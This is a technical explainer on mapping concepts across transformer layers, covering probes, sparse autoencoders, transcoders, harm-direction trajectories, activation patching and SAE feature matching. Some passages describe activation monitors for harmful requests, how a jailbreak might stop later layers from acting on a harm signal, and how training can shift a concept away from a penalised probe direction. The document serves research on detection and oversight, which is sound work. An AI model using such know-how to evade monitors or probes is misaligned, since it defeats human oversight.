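# Concept maps across transformer layers, and what they show about where a model represents harmful requests

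## Layers, features and what a concept map is

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train chat models to decline certain requests, such as those for help with weapons or burglary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations, have found that many concepts correspond to directions in the vectors that pass through the network. A concept map is a graph of these directions. Each node is a concept at a particular layer, and each edge means that one concept resembles another, tends to occur with it, or influences it. Researchers can use the map to study at which layers a model represents a request as harmful, and whether that representation affects the reply.

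### One request, layer by layer

When a language model receives the request "How do I get onto my neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password?", it splits the text into tokens and looks up a vector for each one. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon, a model with 32 layers in which each vector has 4,096 entries.

Every layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, takes a weighted sum of their vectors and multiplies the result by a learned matrix. This can add to the vector at "Wi-Fi" the information that the network belongs to a neighbour. The MLP works on one position at a time. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes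 the MLP's first weight matrix as a set of pattern detectors. Each detector contributes its own output vector, scaled by how strongly it responds.

Attention and the MLP both add their output to the vector that is already there. At a given position, layer $l$ computes

$$x_l^{\text{mid}} = x_{l-1} + \text{Attn}_l, \qquad x_l = x_l^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}_l(x_l^{\text{mid}}).$$

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, a view that goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). An equation in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) expresses the stream after any layer as the initial vector plus the updates that each layer so far has added to it.

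After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by one more matrix to get a score for every possible next token. Because this step is linear and the stream is a sum, Ferrando and colleagues can split each score into one contribution per model component. A researcher can then measure how far the MLP at layer 20 pushed the reply towards "Sorry". (The split is exact only if the researcher holds fixed the normalisation step, which rescales the vector.) Whatever a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. If the MLP at layer 14 adds a vector that marks the request as harmful, the same vector may well be visible at layers 15, 16 and 17, even though those layers did not help compute it. This accounts for much of the difficulty in saying where a model represents harm.

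Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so at the position of "neighbour's" the model has no information yet about the missing password. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* points out that only the final prompt token has access to the entire input, and the model computes the first token of its reply from that position. The final token is therefore a natural place to measure anything that depends on the whole request.

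### Directions and probes

A direction is a vector along which a concept is assumed to vary. The simplest way to find one is to take a difference of means. A researcher runs a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones through the model, averages the residual stream at layer $l$ over each set, subtracts the harmless average from the harmful one, and scales the result to unit length. The dot product of a new request's vector with this direction measures how far the request lies towards the harmful side.

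The recipe assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which says that networks encode concepts as directions. In *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) find much stronger support for the weak version, that some concepts are encoded this way, than for the strong version, that all are. They also discuss superposition, the idea that a network may represent more concepts than its vectors have dimensions. The directions then overlap, so a change along one can disturb others.

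The direction that separates a concept is specific to a layer. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) studies the ranges of layers over which a concept becomes separable, and its companion paper, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026), measures how far the separating direction turns within them. The mean cosine between the direction at the start and end of a range was 0.285, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. A harm vector from layer 10 may therefore work poorly at layer 20.

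A linear probe is a classifier whose learned weights define a direction in activation space. The usual form, described in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024), is a logistic regression that multiplies the activation vector by these weights and converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. High accuracy on new examples shows that the vector contains information that predicts the label, but the probe may still rely on something that only correlates with the concept. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that actually detects the identity of individual words. Similarly, a harm probe could detect words such as "password" instead of harm.

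### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Probes need a concept chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, from the activations themselves, and a human or another model names them afterwards. For an activation $x$ it computes

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives every feature a score. The rule $\sigma$ selects a few features and sets the coefficients of the rest to zero. The decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ holds one direction per feature, and the weighted sum of the selected directions is the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training reduces the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ while keeping the number of active features small.

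Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, compares the common selection rules. TopK keeps the $k$ largest positive scores, ReLU keeps every positive score, and JumpReLU keeps each score that exceeds a threshold specific to its feature. Public TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, a small open research model, keep 16 of 32,768 features at each position. At layers 3 and 4 they leave 12.5 and 14.8 per cent of the variance unexplained. A concept that lies in this remainder, called the reconstruction error, cannot appear as a node in a map. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, also stress that SAE features are not the only way to decompose a model's activity.

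An SAE describes a state of the network. A transcoder describes a computation: it takes the input of an MLP and predicts that MLP's output, again through a few active features. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write it as

$$\text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}},$$

which looks almost the same as the SAE. The difference lies in the training target, since the error term is now $\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2$, to which they add a penalty on the size of the coefficients. The payoff comes when one traces a feature through an MLP. The original MLP spreads a feature over very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, whereas the transcoder lets a researcher read a link between two features largely off the weights. This convenience does not seem to cost much in legibility.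 When Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random features of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which was which, they could interpret 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of transcoder. It uses per-layer transcoders, each of which imitates a single MLP. In the other kind, cross-layer transcoders, features jointly predict contributions to the outputs of all downstream MLPs.

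### The map as a graph

A concept map is a weighted graph $G = (V, E)$. Each node in $V$ is a pair $(l, c)$ of a layer and a concept, together with a vector that represents $c$ at $l$. Each edge in $E$ joins two nodes, and its weight is the value of a specified relation between them. Harm at layer 12 and harm at layer 20 are separate nodes because the direction that represents harm rotates between layers. Maps of a single prompt often also index nodes by token position.

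Whether an edge has a sign or a direction depends on the relation it represents. If the relation is cosine similarity between two vectors, the edge has a sign but no direction, because cosine similarity is symmetric. An arrow on such an edge shows only which layer comes first. If the relation is how often two features are active on the same inputs, the edge has neither sign nor direction. If the relation is an estimate of influence, meaning how much a change in one concept would change a later one, the edge has both. A positive edge means that the earlier concept strengthens the later one, and a negative edge means that it weakens it.

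Research groups have drawn graphs of this type under various names. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, represent image classifiers as directed acyclic graphs whose nodes are concept vectors at chosen layers and whose edges are scalar contributions. In one example, "wheel" and "asphalt" at one layer feed "wheel on the road" at the next, on the way to the label "tow truck". Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, link SAE features by cosine similarity and call the result a flow graph. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines a circuit as a sparse subgraph of a model's computation whose directed, weighted edges represent causal influence.

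For the Wi-Fi request, a map with four nodes might look like the table below. The layers and numbers are invented. The influence column gives the change in the later concept's strength per unit of change in the earlier one.

| Earlier node | Later node | Cosine similarity | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5, Wi-Fi password | Layer 12, access without consent | 0.30 | +0.4 |
| Layer 5, Wi-Fi password | Layer 17, harmful request | 0.05 | −0.2 |
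| Layer 12, access without consent | Layer 17, harmful request | 0.55 | +0.7 |
| Layer 17, harmful request | Layer 23, refusal | 0.10 | +0.6 |

The negative edge would make sense if most questions about Wi-Fi passwords in the training data were ordinary technical support, so that the topic alone was evidence against harm. In the last row, the two vectors have little similarity, but one strongly affects the other. A map built only from similarity would omit that edge, so it would not show the step from a harmful request to a refusal. Whether real models represent harm and refusal separately in this way has to be tested.

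### Three meanings of "where"

"Where a model represents harm" can mean where we can detect the concept, where the model computes it, or where later layers use it, and these can be different layers.

A concept is readable at any layer where a probe recovers it. Researchers need to know which layers these are to place a monitor, a classifier that runs on activations and triggers an alert. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), for instance, fits a harm direction at every layer for use in moderation. A monitor can work regardless of how the concept got to a layer, and an early layer where it works may be attractive because the system can then stop a request sooner.

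Knowing where a concept is readable, though, can be almost no help in finding the mechanism behind it. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe on the full 4,096-dimensional state of Chameleon-7B, a model for images and text, separated the tasks at every layer, so its results gave no information about location. A probe restricted to one direction narrowed the location to layers 0 to 15 but could not single out layer 5, where an intervention had the largest effect. Henry similarly criticizes the habit of picking the "best layer" because it shows where a concept is most readable but not how it got there.

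A layer computes a concept if its attention or MLP adds that concept to the residual stream. To find this layer, Laptev and colleagues compare a feature with the features of the previous layer's stream and of the current layer's attention and MLP outputs. If the feature closely matches only one in the previous stream, the layer has probably just passed it on. If it matches one in the attention or MLP output but none in the previous stream, they call it newborn. A match with both suggests that the layer processed an existing feature.

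Henry suggests using profiles of concept formation to study what alignment training, the stage that teaches a model to behave acceptably, changes in a base model. A fall in a probe's reading is weak evidence of such changes, because training can move a concept to another direction, where the old probe misses it. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains that this can happen if developers penalise the original direction during training while the concept still helps the model earn reward. An auditor who knows which components compute the concept can check whether those components have changed.

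A concept is in use at a layer if later computation depends on it there. Hu and colleagues distinguish information that a researcher can decode from information that the model uses in later computation. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects and found middle-layer vectors that influenced the answer even though a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, the count was easy to read but had no causal influence on the output. Because these were vision models, the results don't show which layers matter for harm in a chat model, but they do show that a model may not use information that a probe can read.

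Predicting failures depends on knowing how later layers use the harm concept. If a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round refusals) leaves the concept intact but stops later layers from responding to it, a monitor that reads the concept would still flag the request, but the model would comply. If the jailbreak keeps the concept from forming, both the monitor and the refusal would fail. Kowal and colleagues already use their connectomes for the same kind of diagnosis, to find where mistakes arise in image classifiers.

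### Ablation, steering and patching

To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change its activations while it runs. In ablation, they remove something and observe the effect. Zero ablation sets a component's output, or a feature's coefficient, to zero. To ablate a direction $v$, researchers subtract the part of the activation $x$ that lies along it, which gives $x' = x - \frac{x \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\,v$. Mean ablation replaces a value with its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation for a component's activations, because zero has no special meaning for them.

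Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation, $x' = x + \alpha v$. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it. The experimenter has to choose the layer, the token positions and the size of $\alpha$. With an SAE, one can instead steer by rescaling a feature's coefficient. In Li's notation, multiplying the coefficient $u_i$ of a feature with direction $d_i$ by $\alpha$ adds $(\alpha - 1)u_i d_i$ to the activation, so zero ablation is the case $\alpha = 0$. Steering tests what a concept can do at a chosen strength, which the model may never reach by itself.

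Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. It takes two prompts and three passes through the model (*PatchLens*, 2026). One could pair the request about the neighbour's Wi-Fi with "How do I get onto my own Wi-Fi without the password?", which the model presumably answers. The first two passes record what the model does with each prompt. The third reruns one prompt with the activation at a chosen layer and position replaced by its counterpart from the other prompt. Copying from the refused request into the answered one tests whether that activation is sufficient to cause a refusal, and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two tests are not symmetric. If either of two components can trigger the refusal alone, the model still refuses when only one is overwritten with its harmless counterpart, so a researcher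 who ran only the test for necessity, one component at a time, would miss both.

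## Following one harm direction through the layers

The simplest concept map of harm is a chain with one node per layer. Each node holds the direction that best separates harmful from harmless requests at its layer. Each edge joins two neighbouring layers, and its weight is the cosine between their directions. For any request, a researcher can measure how far the activation at each layer points along that layer's direction. Plotted against depth, these measurements form a curve. Several groups have used such curves to argue that models detect harm at a particular depth.

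### Fitting the direction

Let $\mu_l^{+}$ and $\mu_l^{-}$ be the average activations of harmful and harmless requests at layer $l$, and let $\delta_l = \mu_l^{+} - \mu_l^{-}$. If we score each request by the dot product of its activation with a unit vector $v$, the average scores of the two classes differ by $v \cdot \delta_l$. This gap reaches its maximum, $\|\delta_l\|$, only when $v$ points along $\delta_l$, so the difference of means is the direction that puts the class averages furthest apart.

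It ignores how much the scores vary within each class. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) maximises the squared gap relative to that variation:

$$v_l = \arg\max_v \frac{(v \cdot \delta_l)^2}{v^\top S_l\, v} \;\propto\; S_l^{-1}\delta_l,$$

where $S_l$ is the covariance matrix within the classes. Suppose activations had only two coordinates, the class averages differed by 1 in both, and the variance was 4 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second, with no correlation. The difference of means weights the coordinates equally and puts the averages 0.89 standard deviations apart. LDA gives the noisy coordinate a quarter of the weight of the other and gets 1.12.

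A logistic regression probe gives the same direction as LDA if both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, because the log-odds of harm are then $\delta_l^\top S_l^{-1} x$ plus a constant. Real activations may not meet this condition. A probe with thousands of weights can also combine many weak signals, each of which separates the class averages only slightly. So the "harm direction" at a layer depends on the method as well as the model.

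### Harm trajectories

In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt fit an LDA direction at every layer and compute the cosine between it and the hidden state $h_l$ at the last token of the prompt:

$$p_l = \frac{h_l \cdot v_l}{\|h_l\|\,\|v_l\|}.$$

They call the sequence of these values a harm trajectory. They fitted the directions on WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts labelled harmful or harmless. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, the values for harmful prompts stay near zero until about layer 8, rise steadily through the middle layers and end above roughly 0.4. The values for harmless prompts stay flat or fluctuate around zero. Mistral-7B, OLMo2-7B and Qwen3-8B show the same pattern.

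A rising cosine means that the component along $v_l$ makes up a larger share of the hidden state. It doesn't measure how well the layer separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. If every harmful prompt scored 0.02 at some layer and every harmless one 0.01, the layer would separate them perfectly, but the curve would still look flat. The near-zero values before layer 8 are therefore weak evidence that the model has no information about harm in those layers.

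Mohammad and Bayazıt also turned the trajectories into a detector, HERALD. It summarises each curve in seven numbers, including the final value, the total rise, the fraction of steps at which the curve goes up, and the onset layer, where the projection first exceeds a threshold. A very small neural network then uses these numbers to classify the prompt. They trained it on WildGuardMix and tested it on eight benchmarks. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that are flagged (100 is perfect), and averaged it over the harmful and harmless classes.

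HERALD's average F1 ranged from 84.7 on Qwen3-8B to 89.3 on OLMo2-7B. The best of four guard models, which are separate networks that read the text of the prompt, scored 87.8. On WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, HERALD on OLMo2-7B scored 98.4 and the best guard model 96.9. Because WildJailbreak shares source material with the training data, HERALD was also tested on 412 jailbreaks that had little wording in common with the training set and used attack strategies absent from it. Its score fell to 95.7, compared with 94.8 for the best guard model. HERALD trailed the best guard model on ToxicChat and on OpenAI's moderation set, which contain more implicit harms.

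The controls suggest that much of the detector's success comes from simpler features than the intent of the request. When Mohammad and Bayazıt replaced the fitted directions with random ones, average F1 was still between 76.9 and 79.9, compared with about 50 for guessing on a balanced set. The fitted directions scored about nine points higher than the random ones. Reading the first token of the prompt instead of the last gave 79.3 to 82.4. The activation at the first token does not depend on later tokens, so this result cannot reflect an understanding of the request. Perhaps harmful and harmless prompts in these datasets tend to open with different words.

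The onset layers support the same conclusion. In Llama, jailbreaks cross the threshold at layer 7.4 on average, direct harmful requests at 14.2 and social stereotypes at 19.4. Mohammad and Bayazıt attribute the good results on jailbreaks to the way these prompts hide their purpose at first and reveal it step by step. But the prompts reveal it over the course of the text, while the trajectory runs through the layers, and the last token can attend to the whole prompt from the first layer onwards. If the onset layer measured how long the model takes to work out the intent, we'd expect disguised requests to cross the threshold later than direct ones. They cross it earlier, which would make sense if jailbreaks have a recognisable style, such as a long role-play set-up, that early layers can already represent.

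### The Concept Allocation Zone

A gradual rise has no obvious single location, and Henry proposes to describe it by a range of layers, the Concept Allocation Zone. The main measure is the separation between two classes of text at layer $l$,

$$S(l) = \frac{\|\mu_l^{+} - \mu_l^{-}\|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_l^{+} + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_l^{-}\right)}},$$

where $\Sigma_l^{+}$ and $\Sigma_l^{-}$ are the covariance matrices of the classes and the trace $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up the variance over all coordinates. A zone is the stretch around a peak of this curve, from one local minimum to the next. Velocity is the change in $S$ between adjacent layers after smoothing, so a positive value means that the classes are moving apart. Coherence is the share of all variance, with both classes pooled, that lies along its largest principal component. It shows how concentrated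 the activations are, but that component need not be the one that separates the classes.

Henry applied these measures to 35 models from eight families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The seven concepts were credibility, certainty, causation, temporal order, sentiment, negation and moral valence. Harm was not included. Each concept had 250 contrasting pairs of texts, all written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. On average, a concept had 2.2 zones per model. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, the separation for temporal order peaks at layer 4 and again, more strongly, at layer 12. A search for only the best layer would miss the earlier peak.

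The directions at a shallow and a deep peak are also quite different. Their cosine similarity averaged between 0.12 and 0.41, depending on the concept, compared with about 0.02 for random vectors. The model may have two separate features that distinguish the same texts, or one direction that turns gradually from layer to layer. Henry described an abrupt transition between two encodings in May 2026 but withdrew that claim in a revision that August. The revision also reports that none of the framework's seven predictions was confirmed. One prediction was that concepts form in a consistent order across architectures, but the median rank correlation behind it fell from 0.47 to 0.05 when Henry recomputed it. The remaining findings are mostly descriptive. Separation curves often have several peaks, and reporting only the best layer hides them.

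Detection, though, seems to work almost as well with a single layer. On OLMo2-7B, Mohammad and Bayazıt got an F1 of 88.5 with the best layer and 89.3 with the whole trajectory.

### Self-harm and the last layers

Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) provide the most detailed data on how a harm-related direction rotates across layers, in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*. They ran social media posts about self-harm and control posts through four small chat models. The posts came from two datasets, X-Sensitive (400 posts) and SH-Detection (600). At every layer, they trained a logistic regression probe and computed the difference of means.

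They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a random self-harm post receives a higher score than a random control post. They scored the difference of means by Cohen's $d$, the distance between the two classes' average scores in standard deviations. The table gives both at the layer where the probe did best.

| Model | X-Sensitive: AUC | X-Sensitive: $d$ | SH-Detection: AUC | SH-Detection: $d$ |
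|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.703 | 0.95 | 0.923 | 2.03 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.808 | 1.26 | 0.952 | 2.06 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.804 | 1.14 | 0.972 | 2.08 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.817 | 0.71 | 0.969 | 1.18 |

Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros conclude that self-harm becomes clearest in the last 3 to 7 per cent of the network. The best layer was always the last or second to last. I would not put too much weight on this position, because they did not normalise the activations before training the probes. They used the same regularisation penalty at every layer, which restricts a probe less where activations are larger. If activations grow with depth, as they commonly do in these models, late layers have an advantage unrelated to self-harm.

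The difference of means and the probe give different best layers for the same model and posts. In Llama 3.2-3B on SH-Detection, $d$ peaks at layer 14 of 28, while the probe keeps improving until layer 27.

The two measures diverge for Gemma-3-4B, which has the highest AUC on X-Sensitive and nearly the highest on SH-Detection, but the lowest $d$ on both. If scores along the difference of means were normally distributed with equal spread, a $d$ of 1.18 would correspond to an AUC of about 0.80, well below the probe's 0.969. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros suggest that Gemma spreads the signal over many dimensions, which a probe can combine but a difference of means mostly cannot. If so, a chain of mean-difference nodes would understate how much of the signal Gemma represents.

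The directions rotate substantially across the network. Directions from adjacent layers had average cosines of 0.76 to 0.92, but those from the first and last thirds of the network had average cosines of only 0.14 to 0.38. Small rotations can add up to this difference. A cosine of 0.9 is an angle of about 26 degrees, and four such rotations in the same plane exceed a right angle. Every edge in a chain can therefore be strong even when the nodes at its ends have little in common. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros infer that an early direction does not transfer to late layers. This is plausible, but a cosine of 0.2 is still well above chance in spaces of this size. Scoring late activations with an early direction would test the inference directly.

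This is compatible with the apparently conflicting result of Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*. They searched a pretrained model for the layer where safe and unsafe texts are easiest to separate, and report that one direction at that layer is enough for a simple linear classifier. They tested this on material from eight domains, including law, finance and cybersecurity, and in 16 languages besides English. A good direction can exist at one layer and a quite different one at another. Their result supports placing a monitor at a single layer, but it doesn't show that the concept is confined to that layer or that the same direction would work elsewhere.

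### One harm node or many

A single harm node may also be too coarse, because fraud, weapons and racial hatred have little in common apart from being harmful. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) trained 55 probes at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one for each subcategory of harm. Each probe learned from the layer's attention output on the tokens of 10 harmful prompts and 10 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Mean accuracy on held-out data was 0.90.

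To count the distinct directions among these probes, they stacked the 55 weight vectors into a matrix and computed its singular values. The effective rank is the smallest number of singular directions that account for a chosen share of the sum of the squared singular values. At a share of 95 per cent, it was 1 in every layer except the second to last, which means that the 55 probes in each of those layers point in almost the same direction. If each weight vector is split into a common part and a perpendicular part of its own, the individual part is typically less than a quarter as long as the common one.

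Shah and colleagues take this as evidence that harmfulness occupies a low-dimensional subspace. The experiment allows a less interesting explanation. All 55 probes contrast questions from one harm dataset with Alpaca instructions, so they can all rely on whatever distinguishes the two sources, including phrasing. Three of their other results fit this reading:

- When they grouped the weight vectors by similarity, the groups matched the dataset's own harm categories no better than chance (the average adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for random groupings and 1 for identical ones, was 0.0003).
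- The probes for weapons at layer 16 and data theft at layer 19 share nine of their ten highest-scoring words, among them "Halifax", "spokesman" and "the".
- On new data, which combined harmful requests from HarmBench with school mathematics problems, mean accuracy dropped to 0.65.

They also removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. Mean accuracy was still about 0.87. The difference between the two sets of prompts is therefore not confined to one direction per layer, even if one direction is enough to classify them. So we can't assume that a node with a single vector captures the whole difference.

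Some researchers compute subcategory directions at only one layer. The LessWrong post *harmfulness directions in olmo* uses layer 15, which has the highest AUC for harm in general. Fixing the layer makes it easy to compare checkpoints of the same model. But if categories differ in depth as much as the onset layers reported by Mohammad and Bayazıt suggest, the chosen layer will be closer to the best layer for some categories than for others.

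Two harm directions at the same layer can be far apart by chance, so the angle between them needs a baseline before we draw them as separate nodes. *When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill* (2026) provides one for two kinds of unsafe prompt: ordinary textual jailbreaks and instructions that become dangerous when a robot carries them out. At layer 27 of Qwen2.5-3B, the probes for the two kinds were 76 degrees apart, while probes trained on random splits of the same 300 unsafe prompts were 60 degrees apart on average. The observed angle is ten standard deviations above this baseline, which supports treating the two kinds as distinct, but most of the angle comes from noise in the fitting rather than a difference in meaning.

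### Topic, wording and intent

A curve that rises along freshly fitted directions shows that the labelled sets become easier to tell apart, or at least that their difference takes up more of the activation. To see what else could produce it, suppose that the activation at layer $l$ has a part that depends on topic and a part that depends on intent:

$$x_l = m_l + a\,t_l + b\,u_l + \text{noise}.$$

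Here $m_l$ is common to all prompts, $a$ is how dangerous the topic sounds, $b$ is how harmful the intent is, and $t_l$ and $u_l$ are the vectors with which the layer represents them. The difference of means is then

$$\delta_l = \Delta a\,t_l + \Delta b\,u_l,$$

where $\Delta a$ and $\Delta b$ are the average differences between the harmful and the harmless set. If the harmful prompts are about explosives and the harmless ones about recipes, $\Delta a$ is large. The curve can then rise simply because the middle layers represent topics more strongly, even if $u_l$ is zero everywhere and the model has no representation of intent at all. Wording, length and style can enter in the same way.

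Some of the apparent harm signal could also be a language signal if harmful and harmless prompts are not balanced by language. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) compares the directions of harm features with those of features for the prompt's language. In Llama, the cosines between them are 0.15 to 0.27 in the early layers, and the average rises to 0.30 in the late layers, where the safety signal is strongest.

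The remedy is to choose prompts so that $\Delta a$ is close to zero, which existing studies do to varying degrees. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) pairs a question about building an explosive device at home with one about building a birdhouse at home. The two questions share a sentence structure but have completely different topics. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) comes closer to what we need by pairing each unsafe prompt with a safe one that has similar syntax and a different intent. However, it then follows *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) in selecting the direction that best suppresses refusals, which may favour a refusal direction over one for harm.

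Bad pairs are hard to notice from the curve. Henry describes a check of a related set of texts, in which human raters examined ten pairs for moral valence and found none of them clean. The pairs contrasted good with bad instead of contrasting texts that involve morality with texts that do not. A probe can separate such pairs well, so its accuracy can be high even when it has learned the wrong concept.

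A better test would use three groups of prompts: harmful requests, harmless requests on the same topics, and harmless requests on unrelated topics. For the neighbour's Wi-Fi, the second group could include "How do I get onto my own Wi-Fi without the password?" and "How do I ask my neighbour for her Wi-Fi password?", so that neither "neighbour" nor "password" alone identifies the harmful request. The researcher would fit the directions on some topics and plot the curves for others. If the curves for the harmful requests and the harmless requests on the same topics rise together, the chain is mostly tracking topic. The chain first gives evidence of intent at the layer where those two curves separate.

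The detection results so far suggest that harm probes respond partly to a prompt's words and partly to something beyond them. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tests this directly. On prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, the probes clearly beat a classifier based on words. On an independent set, much of that advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros found a similar kind of error. Many of their false positives were mental health advocacy or descriptions of someone else's crisis.

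HERALD does better on XSTest, which contains harmless prompts of this kind, with an F1 of 93.7 on Llama. The F1 drops to about 84 when Mohammad and Bayazıt train HERALD on a different dataset, Aegis. So the trajectories probably contain some information about intent, but how much a detector finds depends on its training examples.

Even with matched prompts, the nodes might not represent the same thing. The fitting procedure starts again at every layer, so it could pick up dangerous words at layer 5, the topic at layer 15 and an upcoming refusal at layer 25, and still produce one smooth curve. Mohammad and Bayazıt report that their directions are very stable, with cosines above 0.97, but they compare directions from different samples of the data at the same layer, and any two samples share at least 60 per cent of the data. These cosines show that sampling noise is small, but they don't measure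 whether layer 10 and layer 20 represent the same concept.

One test of persistence is to apply one layer's direction, unchanged, to the other layers. If it still separates matched prompts, that is good evidence that the representation carries over. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have kept the information but rotated it. A researcher can check for this by scoring only the harmful prompts at two layers, using each layer's own direction, and correlating the scores. If both nodes measure the same property, the prompts that score highest at layer 10 should also tend to score highest at layer 20, even if the direction has rotated. A shared confound such as prompt length could also produce a strong correlation, so this test needs matched prompts too. Only an intervention can show whether later layers use what the nodes measure.

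## Matching features between layers by resemblance

A chain of harm directions has one node per layer, so it is obvious which nodes to join. Matching SAE features is harder. The SAEs that Laptev and colleagues used for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, have about 16,000 features each, and each layer's SAE was trained separately. The features are numbered arbitrarily, since reordering them does not change the reconstruction, so feature 412 at layer 12 has no particular connection to feature 412 at layer 13. Before drawing an edge from a layer 12 feature, a researcher has to find which layer 13 feature, if any, continues it.

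### Nearest neighbours and one-to-one assignment

The usual approach compares decoder vectors, the directions that features add to the reconstruction. This makes sense for SAEs on the residual stream, because each layer adds to the vector it receives and so keeps roughly the same coordinates. If $a_i$ and $b_j$ are unit-length decoder vectors at an earlier and a later layer, their cosine similarity is $c_{ij} = a_i \cdot b_j$. The simplest rule matches each feature to the one in the other layer with the highest cosine similarity, so several features can have the same match.

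One-to-one assignment rules this out. It chooses the permutation $\pi$ that maximises the total similarity:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_i c_{i,\pi(i)}.$$

For unit vectors, $\|a_i - b_j\|^2 = 2 - 2c_{ij}$, so the same permutation also minimises the total squared distance. Standard algorithms for the linear assignment problem can find the best permutation of 16,000 features without trying every one, which would be infeasible.

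Suppose each layer has just two features, with these cosines:

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| $a_2$ | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Greedy matching takes the closest pair first. It joins $a_1$ to $b_1$, which leaves $a_2$ with $b_2$, for a total similarity of 1.00. The optimal assignment joins $a_1$ to $b_2$ and $a_2$ to $b_1$, for a total of 1.65. This lowers the similarity of $a_1$'s match by 0.10 but raises that of $a_2$'s match by 0.75.

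The assignment with the highest total isn't necessarily the best map, since it doesn't match the two most similar features with each other. Without the one-to-one rule, the result depends on the direction of the search. Matching each earlier feature to its nearest later one pairs both with $b_1$, so the map shows two concepts merging. Searching in the other direction pairs both later features with $a_1$, so the map shows one concept splitting. We can't tell which map is right from these cosines alone.

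### Matching without data

In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) applied one-to-one assignment to Gemma 2 and called the method SAE Match. It uses only the SAEs' weights and needs no text.

Balagansky and colleagues use JumpReLU SAEs, whose feature thresholds $\theta$ tend to grow with depth, as the hidden states do. To account for this, they multiply each decoder vector by its threshold and divide the encoder weights by it, which they call folding. This leaves the SAE's output unchanged. For the decoder vectors, the best permutation then maximises the sum of $\theta_i\,\theta_{\pi(i)}\,c_{i,\pi(i)}$, so features with high thresholds count for more. Folding improved the matches, as rated by a language model that compared descriptions of the paired features.

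Between layers 19 and 20, matching features by encoder weights alone worked poorly, while matching by decoder weights alone worked about as well as using both. Balagansky and colleagues do not explain why. Perhaps an encoder vector depends more on the rest of its dictionary than a decoder vector does, because it has to detect one feature without responding to others that overlap with it.

In the main test, the language model made about 1,600 comparisons along 100 paths of matched features, labelling each pair of descriptions as the same, possibly the same or different. Hardly any pairs counted as the same in the early layers, but the number began to rise after layer 10. When Balagansky and colleagues started from layers 10, 12 and 20, the similarity declined gradually and remained substantial for about five layers. Chaining the matches between neighbouring layers worked adequately over short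 distances but less well over longer ones.

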